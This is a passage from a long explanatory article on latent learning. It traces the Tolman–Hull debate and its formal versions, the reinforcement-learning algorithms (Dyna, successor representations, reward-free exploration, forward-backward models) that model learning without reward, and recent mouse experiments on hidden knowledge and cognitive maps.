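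MacCorquodale and Meehl, who had worked out the reinforcement explanation of the sudden drop in errors, also did the most to make Tolman's theory precise. In work published in 1953 and 1954 they took as its basic unit an expectancy with three parts: a situation, a response and the outcome that follows. An expectancy grows stronger each time the three occur in that order. The outcome has a value, which depends on how much the animal needs it and how strongly the animal associates it with meeting that need. The tendency to respond is then:

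tendency to respond = strength of the expectancy × value of the expected outcome

Suppose a rat in the Y-maze has an expectancy of 0.8 that turning left leads to food and another of 0.8 that turning right leads to water. While it needs neither, both outcomes have a value near zero and it has no preference. When it becomes hungry, the value of food rises to 1, so its tendency to go left, which is expectancy multiplied by value, rises to 0.8. Its tendency to go right stays near zero. Hull's theory needed a more complicated explanation, a chain of invisible mouth movements, to reach the same result.

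Explaining Blodgett's result requires one more rule, which MacCorquodale and Meehl called inference. If a rat already expects a certain turn to lead to the end box and then finds food in that box, it comes to expect the turn to lead to food. It can do this after one meal, without repeating the turn.

The formal version made the disagreement much clearer. Like Hull's equation, it multiplies something learned by something motivational. In Hull's equation, the learned part is a connection between a situation and a response, with no record of the outcome. In this version, the animal also learns the outcome, so a change in the outcome's value can affect one response without affecting the rest.

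Delmore reports that MacCorquodale and Meehl granted that Tolman's experiments were "embarrassments" for his rivals, but regarded cognitive maps as metaphors that covered serious gaps in his theory. Tolman took some of the criticism well. He wrote that his theory had been fertile, "perhaps fertile primarily because loose", and that the "pseudo-brain model" behind it was far more pseudo than brain.

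### What textbooks made of it

In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004, 21 of them since 1999. The books treated the experiments as conclusive and persistently taught that behavioural theories could not explain latent learning, so the cognitive map was the only explanation left. They also described B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning requires reinforcement. Jensen considers both parts of that description wrong.

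He is right that behavioural theories could explain the results. Hull and Spence revised the original theory to do so, although they had to add a good deal to it, and a fair textbook would include both facts.

The textbooks also generally accepted the cognitive map without question, but later work has weakened one of the best-known arguments for broad maps. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments like the one in which rats chose among a fan of new paths, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take the shortcut. This weakens the case for latent learning much less, because that case rests on other experiments and doesn't require rats to work out a path they have never taken.

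Delmore doubts that Tolman meant his maps as pictures inside the rat's head. On this reading, the map was a metaphor for, and sometimes an actual diagram of, the causes of behaviour that psychologists could study without waiting for physiology. Tolman published about a dozen more articles after 1948 and hardly mentioned maps again, which would be strange if he thought he had discovered them. But in 1948 he wrote that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain", which is harder to reconcile with this reading.

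### Why the dispute ended without a winner

By the 1950s both sides seemed to have lost hope of settling the dispute. Their theories had become more alike, and each was flexible enough to explain most new results. Kendler argued in 1952 that the question of what an animal learns was a blind alley. He regarded terms such as "habit" and "expectancy" as shorthand for relations between conditions and behaviour, so it made no sense to ask which of them was really inside the rat.

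A parallel dispute suggests that the question was also badly framed. In 1946 Tolman and his colleagues used a plus-shaped maze to compare two kinds of learning. Some rats had to go to the same place from different starting points, and others had to make the same turn. The rats that had to go to the same place learned much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that place learning was simpler and more primitive. Many later experiments challenged that conclusion. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, psychologists eventually resolved the controversy by recognising that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on conditions such as the amount of training, what the rat can see and how emotionally aroused it is. Later research linked the two kinds to different brain regions.

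If rats can learn both habits and places, no single maze experiment could have shown that one theory explained all learning. Hull's school still dominated into the 1960s, helped by the 74 doctoral students Spence is said to have trained.

The experiments that remain most convincing are those designed with the other side's explanation in mind. A sudden drop in errors was impressive until Hull pointed out that food changes how hard a rat works. The Y-maze experiments answered that objection, but Spence's school could still explain the results afterwards with anticipatory responses. Testing that explanation would have required its supporters to predict which responses the rats would make, where they would make them, and what the rats would do if those responses did not occur.

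## How a map learned without reward can guide behaviour: algorithms since 1990

In the 1940s Tolman's supporters had no worked-out procedure to show how a cognitive map could lead a rat to food. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* points out that the classic maze experiments came well before dynamic programming, a branch of mathematics that finds the best sequence of actions by working backwards from their results. Reinforcement learning builds on dynamic programming, and since about 1990 researchers in that field have written down several procedures that turn unrewarded exploration into good choices. Researchers can run these procedures on a computer to check which of them produce latent learning.

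The procedures treat a maze as a set of states, the places where the learner can be, and actions that lead from one state to another. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 from one step away and 0.81 from two. A learner with accurate values can find its way by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

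### Why learning from reward alone fails

The standard way to learn values from reward is temporal-difference learning, a modern relative of Thorndike's law of effect. After each step, the learner adds the reward it just received to γ times the value of the state it reached. It then moves the value of the state it left towards that total.

Suppose a corridor runs from A to B to C, where the trial ends, and all the values start at zero. With no food in the corridor, the learner compares zero with zero at every step, so its values never change, however long it explores. If a reward of 1 is then placed at C and, for simplicity, the learner corrects each value fully, the first rewarded run raises the value of C to 1, the second raises B to 0.9, and the third raises A to 0.81. In a maze with the food fourteen steps from the start, the value of the starting point would stay at zero until the fifteenth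 rewarded run.

Tolman and Honzik's rats made far fewer errors after a single meal in the maze. Some versions of temporal-difference learning pass credit back along a whole route after one success, but they don't explain the rats' behaviour either. Under these algorithms, a rat that had explored the maze without reward and a rat new to it would both start with value estimates of zero and improve at the same pace once fed. Exploration could give the first rat an advantage only if something in the maze had been rewarding all along, as the reinforcement theorists suspected.

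Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated a version of the latent learning experiment that rules out hidden rewards and practice on the route. Their agent, a program that chooses actions, first wandered at random through a grid maze. They then placed it at one location several times and rewarded it there, so it never travelled to the reward from anywhere else. Finally, they put it at the start and checked whether its learned values would lead it along the shortest path to the reward. No choice of settings could make a temporal-difference learner pass this test, even when it could look one step ahead.

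### Planning with a learned model

One solution is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. As a Dyna agent moves around, it builds a world model, a record of which state and reward followed each action in each state. Between real steps, it practises with imaginary ones. It picks a state and an action, looks up the result in the model, and updates its values as if it had just made the move.

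In the corridor, exploration would leave the agent with two records, that A leads to B and that B leads to C. Once it finds the reward at C, it can update its values without walking the corridor again. Rehearsing the step from B to C raises B's value to 0.9, and then rehearsing the step from A to B raises A's value to 0.81. If it rehearses the steps in the opposite order, A's value stays at zero until it rehearses the step from A to B again, so the method needs enough rehearsal to work.

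In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a six-by-nine grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal. Without imaginary steps, each trip added only one step to the route the agent had learned. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, the agent was generally following the best path by its fourth trip. This did not test latent learning, because the reward was present from the start. But Russek and colleagues found that a Dyna agent passes their latent learning test if it has time for enough rehearsal, and fails otherwise.

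A world model can also go out of date. Sutton let the agents learn a short path, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the new path after about 800 time steps, while the original version received almost no more reward. In another test, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the old path clear. The only version that found the shortcut gave the agent a bonus for trying actions it had not taken for a long time. When nothing has changed, an agent with this bonus receives slightly less reward because it keeps checking old dead ends.

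### The successor representation

Dyna does much of its work after the reward appears. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed a way to do more of it beforehand. The successor representation is a table, M, with a row and a column for every state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the number of times the learner can expect to visit s′ if it starts from s, with a visit *n* steps away counting as γⁿ of a visit. Two short equations define the table and put it to use:

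M = (I − γT)⁻¹

V = MR

T is a table whose entry for s and s′ is the probability that a learner in s, behaving as usual, goes to s′ next. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. R lists the reward at each state, and V lists the resulting values. The inverse equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, whose terms represent where the learner is now, where it will be after one step, after two, and so on.

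For the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the table is:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without food, R is (0, 0, 0), so every value is zero and gives the learner no basis for preferring one place to another. Adding a reward of 1 at C changes R to (0, 0, 1). The value of A is then 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1, or 0.81. The learner can compute this value as soon as R is updated, whereas temporal-difference learning needed three rewarded runs.

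The equation V = MR therefore separates acquisition from expression. The learner acquires M while it explores, and R determines whether M affects its behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl's version of Tolman's theory had the same form: it multiplied the strength of an expectancy by the value of the expected outcome. Dayan's version adds a rule for learning the expectancies over many steps. After the learner moves from A to B, it shifts A's row of M towards one visit to A plus 0.9 times B's row. This is temporal-difference learning again, with visits in place of rewards. It works in a maze without rewards because every step visits some location.

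The same table can serve different needs. In Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze, a table with a separate row for each turn would show that left leads to food and right leads to water. Hunger puts a reward at the food and thirst puts one at the water, so the rat's choice changes with its need while M stays the same. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a later experiment that fits this account. Thirsty rats that did not need salt pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for the sodium solution pressed more than those that had worked for water, even though the lever now produced nothing.

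### What the table leaves out

T describes the learner's usual behaviour, so M does too. Suppose turning left from the start leads in one step to a crumb worth 0.3, while turning right leads to a junction from which the learner has entered a side room only one time in ten. If a full meal worth 1 is then placed in the side room, the table gives the left turn a value of 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the right turn 0.81 × 0.1, or 0.081, because its entries still reflect the learner's habit of passing the side room nine times out of ten. The learner goes left for the crumb, although going right and then into the side room is worth 0.81.

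Russek and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulated maze. They trained an agent to head for one reward, then introduced it to a larger one in a part of the maze that its habits led away from. When they put it back at the start, it still went for the smaller reward.

Blocked paths cause a different problem. If someone closes the way from B to C, a learner standing at B will soon correct B's row, but A's row will still predict 0.81 of a visit to C until the learner has walked from A again. A simulated agent with such a table went straight up to a new barrier instead of taking a detour. An agent that stored single steps and recalculated M before each choice took the detour at once, but it still went for the smaller reward in the other test. Russek and colleagues built an agent that passed all their tests by combining Dayan's table with Dyna. It replayed old steps between decisions and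 updated the table as if it had always taken the best action available. In the test with the larger reward, they allowed it 10,000 replayed steps.

Another approach is to store the layout itself. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* simulates an agent that tracks where walls and objects are relative to itself. An agent that had recorded a wall before finding any reward could plan around that wall from places it had never visited, while an agent that had recorded only the reward first had to find the wall again.

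### Why some kinds of exploration helped rats more

The table's dependence on past behaviour is a weakness for planning, but it might explain a puzzling result from Karn and Munn, who compared different kinds of early exposure to a Dashiell maze. (The 2026 study that models the experiment uses those names, but its reference list gives a 1946 article by Karn and Porter.) Rats whose exploration trials ended at the future food site went on to learn fastest. Rats that explored for the same length of time but left the maze from wherever they happened to be came second, ahead of rats with no earlier exposure and rats that had only got used to confinement.

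The first two groups learned at different speeds, which would be unexpected if exploration simply gave rats a map of the corridors. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, by Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, proposes that the two groups learned different successor representations. When every trial ends at the same spot, a rat's paths all lead there, so its representation comes to resemble the one it will need when food arrives.

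Menezes and colleagues trained simulated agents in an open grid of 100 squares and in a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze. The agents used a neural network instead of the table. They explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 with a reward at the goal. The researchers also considered a water-maze experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, in which some rats first learned about a platform in the wrong place.

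| Experience before the reward | Rats | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trials end at the future goal | Learned fastest | Learned fastest |
| Exploration ends anywhere | Second fastest | Faster than agents with no exposure, slower than those above |
| Trials end at the wrong place | Slower than unexposed rats at first, then faster | Faster than unexposed agents overall; worst in the first trials when the agents used images |
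| Confinement without exploration | Slower than either group that explored the Dashiell maze | No simulation |

The pattern is right for the groups that explored. After exploration that ended at the goal, the agents' predictions near the goal were already similar to those of an agent that had learned the whole task with reward. Menezes and colleagues also tried a neural-network version of Dyna, whose performance did not depend on the kind of exploration. This supports their view that the effect comes from the successor representation, since a record of single steps contains much less information about habitual routes.

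The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The match is only in rank order, and none of the simulations used a Dashiell maze. When trials ended at a fixed place, the program also repeatedly replayed a step from that place to itself, an unusual addition meant to represent the time a rat spends shut in the goal box. Without this replay, the agents learned slowly or failed to master the task. Agents whose exploration could end anywhere did not get it, so some of the advantage of ending at the goal may come from the replay rather than the paths.

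The model did less well on an experiment by Daub, published in 1933, with one-way doors that stopped rats from retracing their steps. When the doors were in use during learning, rats that had never seen the maze did practically as well as rats that had explored it. In the simulation, the doors helped agents with and without earlier exposure to the maze, but those without it took longer to catch up.

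The simulations make a prediction that Daub's experiment did not test. One-way doors that operate only during exploration should help a learner that uses a successor representation when it later learns the maze without them. The doors made no difference to the Dyna agent.

### Remembering objects before they matter

In most of these simulations the agent is given its exact square, whereas a rat has only what it can see and may need to remember things now out of sight. Wayne, Hung and colleagues built a test of latent learning for agents that see a three-dimensional world through a simulated camera (*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, 2018).

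In the first part of the test, the agent collects four apples, worth 1 point each, in a T-shaped maze. The room at the end of each arm contains a random object, which is worth nothing and can't be picked up. The agent then walks down a long corridor, collecting more apples. Finally, it returns to the maze, where the doors to both rooms are now closed and a glass box displays one of the two objects. The agent can open only one door. It earns 10 points for finding the displayed object and loses 3 for finding the other, so guessing earns 3.5 points on average.

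Two agents that learned only from reward, one with a large external memory, did no better than guessing. Wayne and colleagues' agent, MERLIN, learned to choose the right door. One part of MERLIN compresses what the agent sees, stores it in memory, and learns by predicting what the agent will see next. A separate part reads from that memory to choose actions, and only this part learns by trial and error. When the glass box came into view, MERLIN retrieved its memory of the same object from the first visit.

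The other agents failed because they had to learn from reward what to store. Training adjusted their networks over stretches of only 1.3 seconds, shorter than the walk down the corridor, so the reward for a correct choice at the end could not train them to store the object at the beginning. MERLIN stored the object anyway, because doing so helped it predict what it saw.

MERLIN's success is latent learning in a limited sense. In each episode, it learned where the objects were before that information was useful. But it had trained on the same three-part task over many episodes, earning points for choosing the correct door, so it could learn that the objects would matter. Its memory also learned to predict future reward, in addition to images. Tolman and Honzik's rats had no earlier experience of finding food in a maze that had been empty.

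### What it costs to be ready for any goal

MERLIN had to prepare for one kind of question, whereas Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploration an agent needs to be ready for every possible reward. They studied this because developers often revise a reward several times before an agent behaves as they want, and exploring again for each revision is wasteful.

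In their setting, the agent explores without reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It then receives a reward function, which specifies how much each action in each state is worth, and must work out a good plan using only the data it has already collected. Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their method finds plans whose expected total reward is within a small margin, ε, of the best possible. This guarantee covers any number of reward functions, even if an adversary picks them after seeing how the agent did on earlier ones.

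For each state and time step, the agent sets itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and learns a way to get there. It then collects data by picking at random among the behaviours it has learned, and uses the data to estimate where each action leads. It can ignore states that it could hardly ever reach whatever it did, because a reward there would add almost nothing to the total. The method is "reward-free" in the sense that nobody supplies a reward for the eventual task, but the agent still learns from rewards it generates itself, as a curious rat might.

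With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the number of episodes compares as follows:

| Task | Episodes of exploration |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | about S × A × H² ÷ ε² |
| Any reward, with Jin and colleagues' method | at most about S² × A × H⁵ ÷ ε² |
| Any reward, with the best possible method | at least about S² × A × H² ÷ ε² |

The exploration an agent needs grows with S, the number of states, if it has one known goal, and with S² if it must prepare for any goal. Doubling the size of a maze therefore means about twice as much exploration in the first case and four times as much in the second. An agent with a single goal only has to estimate how good the result of each action is on average. To prepare for every goal, it has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each of the S states, since any of them might turn out to matter.

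In a maze with 72 states, the size of one of the simulated Tolman mazes, preparing for every possible goal takes roughly 72 times as much exploration as preparing for one known goal. If the other terms were equal, the two approaches would break even after about 72 different goals. These are worst-case figures, and a real maze may be much easier because most actions in it have predictable results. The figures also leave a gap between H⁵ and H², and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) noted that researchers still did not understand whether long tasks make this kind of preparation significantly harder.

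### Agents that take a new goal without more training

A successor representation for 72 states has 5,184 entries. A robot with a camera can encounter far more states than any table could list, and it also faces the problem that a single table describes a single way of behaving. Forward-backward representations address both problems. As *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) sets out, they replace the table with two neural networks, F and B, whose outputs are short lists of numbers:

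M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. F summarises where the agent will go if it takes action *a* in state s and then pursues the task z. B summarises the state s′ as a destination. The task z is also a list of numbers, so the networks cover a family of behaviours, one for each z.

In the Y-maze, lists of two numbers would be enough. B could be (1, 0) for the food, (0, 1) for the water and (0, 0) everywhere else. At the junction, F could be (0.9, 0) for turning left and (0, 0.9) for turning right. When a new goal arrives, the agent multiplies the reward at each state by that state's B and averages the results to get z. If the agent is hungry, z is (1, 0), apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the choice. The agent then takes the action with the highest F · z. Left gives 0.9 and right gives 0, so it goes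 left. If it becomes thirsty, z changes to (0, 1) and it goes right, with no change to the networks.

Researchers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as an agent that trains on records of movement without rewards and can then act almost optimally for a broad family of rewards, with no further learning or planning. The agent still needs some information about the new goal. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it gets a sample of states with their rewards and finds z by linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data.

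These networks are difficult to train because F has to predict where the agent will go in pursuit of z, but where the agent goes depends on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) identifies problems with getting this process to settle on an answer, and proposes a simpler version called one-step FB. It learns a representation for one fixed way of behaving, then uses it to choose better actions for each new reward. This is closer to Dayan's original table, and in principle it brings back the old dependence on past behaviour. Even so, one-step FB improved performance on new tasks by 24 percent on average across ten sets of benchmark tasks. *ABI* (2026) simplifies training further by not learning a separate behaviour for each task. It uses a representation learned without reward to score short sequences of actions that other, already trained agents suggest.

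These agents are limited by their data, because they usually learn from a fixed collection of past movements and can't go back to try something missing from it. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes how such an agent may choose actions that the data does not cover and be wrong about where they lead. It also describes collapse, a failure that can occur when a network learns by predicting its own summary of the next state. The network can make prediction easier by giving very different states nearly the same summary. Its predictions then look accurate throughout training, and the problem appears only when a new goal depends on telling those states apart.

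## Mice that know a task before they perform it, 2019–2026

Tolman and his critics had to infer what a rat knew from where it ran and how many wrong turns it made. Researchers can now film every turn an animal makes in a night and record thousands of its neurons over weeks of training. They have also found simple ways to change a test partway through training. With these methods, they can sometimes determine both when an animal learned a skill and when it began to show it.

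### Taking away the water

One method is to stop rewarding the animal for a few minutes and see what it does. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, trained 14 thirsty mice to lick a spout for water after a target tone and to hold back after a second tone, which brought nothing. Each day the mice did a few hundred trials with the spout, then 20 to 40 without it, and then more with it. Without the spout, they could still lick at the air.

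Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice seemed to have learned very little, until the spout disappeared:

| | Spout present | Spout absent | Spout back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licked after the target tone | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| Licked after the other tone | 82% | 16% | 78% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 2.46 | 0.53 |

The last row gives a standard measure of how well an animal tells two signals apart. The score is zero if the animal responds equally often to both. Kuchibhotla and colleagues counted a mouse as an expert when its score passed 2 and it licked after fewer than half of the unrewarded tones. The improvement disappeared when the spout came back, so the mice had not simply mastered the task during the break.

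Seven mice took these tests throughout training. They reached expert level after an average of 1,765 trials when tested without the spout and 4,728 when tested with it. The mice also varied much more with the spout, needing from 2,187 to 8,838 trials, compared with 1,348 to 2,332 without it. Most of the difference between "fast" and "slow" learners was therefore in how soon they expressed what they had learned. In the first 500 trials the mice could hardly tell the tones apart with or without the spout, which suggests that removing it does not produce a good score by itself.

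Kuchibhotla and colleagues tested whether the sight of a spout alone makes thirsty mice lick. They had other mice press a lever, and brought the spout out only to deliver water, so that the mice saw the same thing in both kinds of trial. Wrong presses still fell from 80 to 38 percent when no water was on offer. Six rats also did better without reward in a task with lights, tones and food, as did two ferrets in a task with clicks.

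These animals learned from ordinary rewards, so the experiments don't test whether learning needs reinforcement. They support Tolman's other claim, that performance can lag far behind knowledge. But food led Tolman's rats to show what they knew, whereas the chance of water kept these mice from showing it. The mice may have licked after every tone because, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated, doing so earned the most water early in training. Another possible reason is impulsiveness, since the mice also responded faster when the spout was there.

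### Hidden knowledge or more caution?

A higher score without reward could also come from caution. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022) gave 60 people a similar task with twelve unfamiliar figures. Pressing a button earned 2 cents for six of the figures and lost 2 cents for the other six. In five blocks of trials without feedback or money, people told the two kinds of figure apart better, and d′ rose by 0.47. They also pressed less for both kinds, by 8 percentage points for the figures that had earned money and 15 for those that had lost it.

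Kurtenbach and colleagues compared several mathematical models of these choices. In the best-fitting model, removing feedback lowered people's general readiness to press but did not change how much they relied on what they had learned.

A general reluctance to press can raise the score. Suppose someone presses for 95 percent of the right figures and 60 percent of the wrong ones, which are odds of 19 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If caution cuts all odds to a third, the person presses for 86 percent of the right figures and 33 percent of the wrong ones. Correct presses fall by only 9 percentage points because they were nearly certain to begin with, while wrong presses fall by 27. As a result, d′ goes up slightly, although the person knows nothing new and uses no more of what they know.

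The same calculation doesn't explain the mice's results. To bring their wrong licks down from 82 to 16 percent, caution would have had to divide the odds of licking by about 25. That would also have cut their correct licks from 91 percent to about 30, but those stayed at 89. Kuchibhotla and colleagues had tried a model with a general shift of this kind, and it fitted the mice less well than one that changed only the strength of the learned signals against responding. So the mice probably did have knowledge they weren't showing. The human experiment shows that a better overall score isn't enough to prove hidden knowledge, and that a tester has to look at the right and wrong responses separately.

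The people also had a good reason to press more when there was feedback, because pressing was the only way to find out what a figure was worth. Some of the errors in a rewarded test may therefore be attempts to gather information.

### Looking for the knowledge in the brain

Celine Drieu, Kuchibhotla and others at Johns Hopkins University next recorded neurons in the auditory cortex, a brain area that handles sound, while mice learned to lick after one tone and not another. According to OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), the recordings began with the first training session and showed that the mice had learned the task in 20 to 40 tries. The mice kept licking at the wrong times long afterwards. Once they had mastered the task and stopped making these errors, the auditory cortex was no longer involved.

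This is far quicker than the 1,765 trials of the earlier study, but it may be the time mice take to first associate a tone with water, while the earlier figure may be the time they take to reach expert performance. In the earlier study, the mice did poorly for the first few hundred trials even with the spout removed. If both results hold, a recording can for a time detect learning that no behavioural test has yet picked up.

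Kuchibhotla thinks the mice were experimenting when they made many of the later errors. He said the team could tell whether a mouse had made a mistake or "just wanted to give the other option a shot". The recordings are good evidence that errors that looked alike had different causes, but they don't establish that the mice were curious. These mice, too, were working for water, and a thirsty mouse that knew the rule but licked on impulse might also show brain activity typical of an animal that knows the rule.

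### A night in a labyrinth

Laboratory mice often take hundreds or thousands of attempts to learn the tasks researchers set them. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the tasks themselves were part of the reason. They connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze whose corridors forked at 63 junctions and led to 64 dead ends. They then left the mouse alone overnight and filmed it from below for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get a drop of water at one dead end, at most every 90 seconds. Ten others had unlimited water in their cages and none in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, which left nine in that group to study.

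A mouse in the maze made about 2,000 choices an hour, and all ten thirsty mice found the water within 34 minutes. The shortest route from the entrance required six correct choices in a row, each from three options, so it was one of 729 possible sequences, equivalent to about 9.5 bits of information. After about ten rewards, the mice had cut their rate of wrong turns by almost two thirds, and perfect runs were common. Even late in the night, though, only about three quarters of their runs to the water were perfect.

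The mice weren't finding the water by following a scent trail. Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four experienced mice, so that any scent marks on the walls and floor led to the wrong place. Three went straight to the water on their next visit, and the fourth made one wrong stop first.

At least five of the ten mice improved in sudden jumps. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds, began collecting it five times as often at 23 minutes, and only at about 35 minutes started taking long, direct routes to it from distant parts of the maze. This second jump did not increase how much water it got. The mouse apparently learned to collect water efficiently before it learned how the rest of the maze connected to the water's location.

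For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues cite a common task in which a mouse turns a small wheel left or right to report where a light appeared. The task requires learning only one bit of information, yet mice need around 10,000 attempts over three to six weeks to reach their best performance, which isn't very good. The researchers estimate that a mouse may need 5,000 rewards to learn that one bit, compared with ten rewards to learn ten bits in the maze.

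The comparison shows that slow progress on a standard task is a poor measure of how fast mice can learn. It doesn't show that a mouse at the wheel knows the answer from the start, as the mice in the tone experiments did before their behavior showed it. Mice live in tunnels and have no natural use for steering wheels, and a count of bits doesn't measure how strange a task is to the animal. Counting rewards is also misleading. With 90 seconds between drops, a mouse needs at least 13.5 minutes to collect ten rewards. If it stays in the maze, it makes about 450 choices in that time. If it learns the layout from those choices, as Tolman would have expected, it has learned from far more than ten experiences.

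The nine unrewarded mice are the obvious ones to examine for latent learning. They spent 44 percent of the night in the maze, almost as much as the thirsty mice, and searched it just as efficiently, visiting new dead ends much sooner than an animal turning at random would. But efficient searching doesn't require a map. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a mouse that had no memory of places and followed four simple habits, such as seldom doubling back and tending to alternate left and right turns. The simulated mouse was about 87 percent as efficient as a real one.

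The experiment had no equivalent of Tolman and Honzik's eleventh day. Nobody made the unrewarded mice thirsty, turned on the water and compared them with newcomers, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a hidden map in these animals remains to be tested. The old objection that exploring is itself rewarding would apply fully to such a test. The mice were most likely to enter the maze just after returning from it, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the mice find patrolling it rewarding.

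Rosenberg and colleagues do report one striking ability that the mice showed without a water reward. On their first trip into the maze, nearly all the mice went to the far end of some branch and later left by a direct route, often not the one they had taken in. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as learning the way home in a single visit. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because every trip that ends must end with some direct run to the exit, and an animal that seldom turns back in mid-corridor will nearly always begin that run at a dead end. Evidence that the mice knew the way would have to show that they got out sooner than a simulated mouse with the same turning habits and no memory.

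### A shortcut between two meals

*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that mice can have something like a map. The researchers hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round, open arena 120 centimetres across. Mice that came in by a different door each time failed to learn where the food was, despite pictures on the walls that could have guided them. Mice that always used the same door learned quickly. When the researchers moved the door, these mice ignored the pictures and ran to the spot at the same distance and in the same direction from the new door. They must have been tracking their own movements from the door, an ability called path integration.

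Eight mice then learned two food sites, first A over 18 trials and then B over nine. On the final test, both sites were empty. Five mice went to B and then ran on to A, where they had not found food for four days.

A mouse could do this by subtraction. If A is 70 centimetres ahead of the door and 30 to the left, and B is 40 ahead and 30 to the right, then A is 30 centimetres ahead of B and 60 to the left. A mouse that had memorised only the movements from the door to A and from the door to B would have to go back to the door and start again. Krishnan and Cowan (2024), in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion*, a commentary on the experiment, give this as the reason to think the mice were using a map.

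The design avoids a weakness of Tolman's 1946 shortcut experiment, in which a lamp marked the end of the route. Xu and colleagues used no landmarks, and they washed and turned the floor between trials to keep the mice from following scent trails. They also repeated the test with eight more mice that started from the opposite door, and these ran between the two places where the food would have been relative to that door. But while learning B, three of the five mice in the main test had sometimes checked A first and then run directly to B, where they found food, so they had already practised the shortcut in the other direction. The other two provide stronger evidence that mice can take a new route. All the mice had learned both sites for food, so the experiment provides evidence about what animals learn but doesn't show whether they need a reward to learn it.

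### Ten days of wallpaper

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) directly tested learning without reward. Mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors shown on screens. The walls were covered with photographs of natural textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of the two corridors. Another group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but was not thirsty and got no water. A third group saw only striped walls. The researchers made 89 recordings in 19 mice, and each recording covered about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at once.

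After about two weeks, the thirsty mice licked in anticipation in the right corridor, and many more neurons in the visual areas near the midline of the brain responded to one texture and not the other. Nearly the same change, which neuroscientists would ordinarily attribute to learning the task, appeared in the mice that never had a task, but not in those that saw stripes. The experiment gave the same result with a finer distinction, between two different pictures of leaves. Thirsty mice learned that only one of the pictures meant water, and their brains came to represent the two more distinctly, as did the brains of the unrewarded mice.

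One change, in visual areas further forward, did need reward. Some neurons there became more active as a thirsty mouse ran down the rewarded corridor and fell quiet when the water came. Their activity began to rise seconds before the first lick and was higher on trials when the mouse wrongly expected water and licked. Unrewarded mice had no comparable signal. This division resembles the successor representation's separation of a learned table of places from a list of rewards, though the midline neurons responded to the walls' appearance and did not record a sequence of positions.

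To test whether the changes that occurred without reward were useful, Zhong and colleagues divided 23 new mice into three groups. Eleven mice spent ten days running past the textures without reward, seven ran past stripes instead, and five had no such exposure. All the mice then trained for five days to lick for water in one of two textured corridors. On the first day they had to lick to get the water, the mice that had seen the textures already distinguished the corridors, and one of them stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. The other two groups did not yet distinguish them. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the early exposure gave the mice a head start of a day or more but no clear lasting advantage.

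Of these experiments, this one is the least open to the objection that a hidden reward drove the learning. Running and returning to the cage may both be pleasant, but the mice that saw stripes did both and showed no benefit. Any such pleasure was also the same in both textured corridors, so it could not have taught a mouse to prefer one. The mice did not learn to drink from the spout until their virtual runs were over, and they learned with the screens blank so that they would not associate the water with the walls. A critic could still say that natural textures are more interesting than stripes and that interest is a reward, but that reward would have to teach an animal to tell the textures apart without making it prefer either one.

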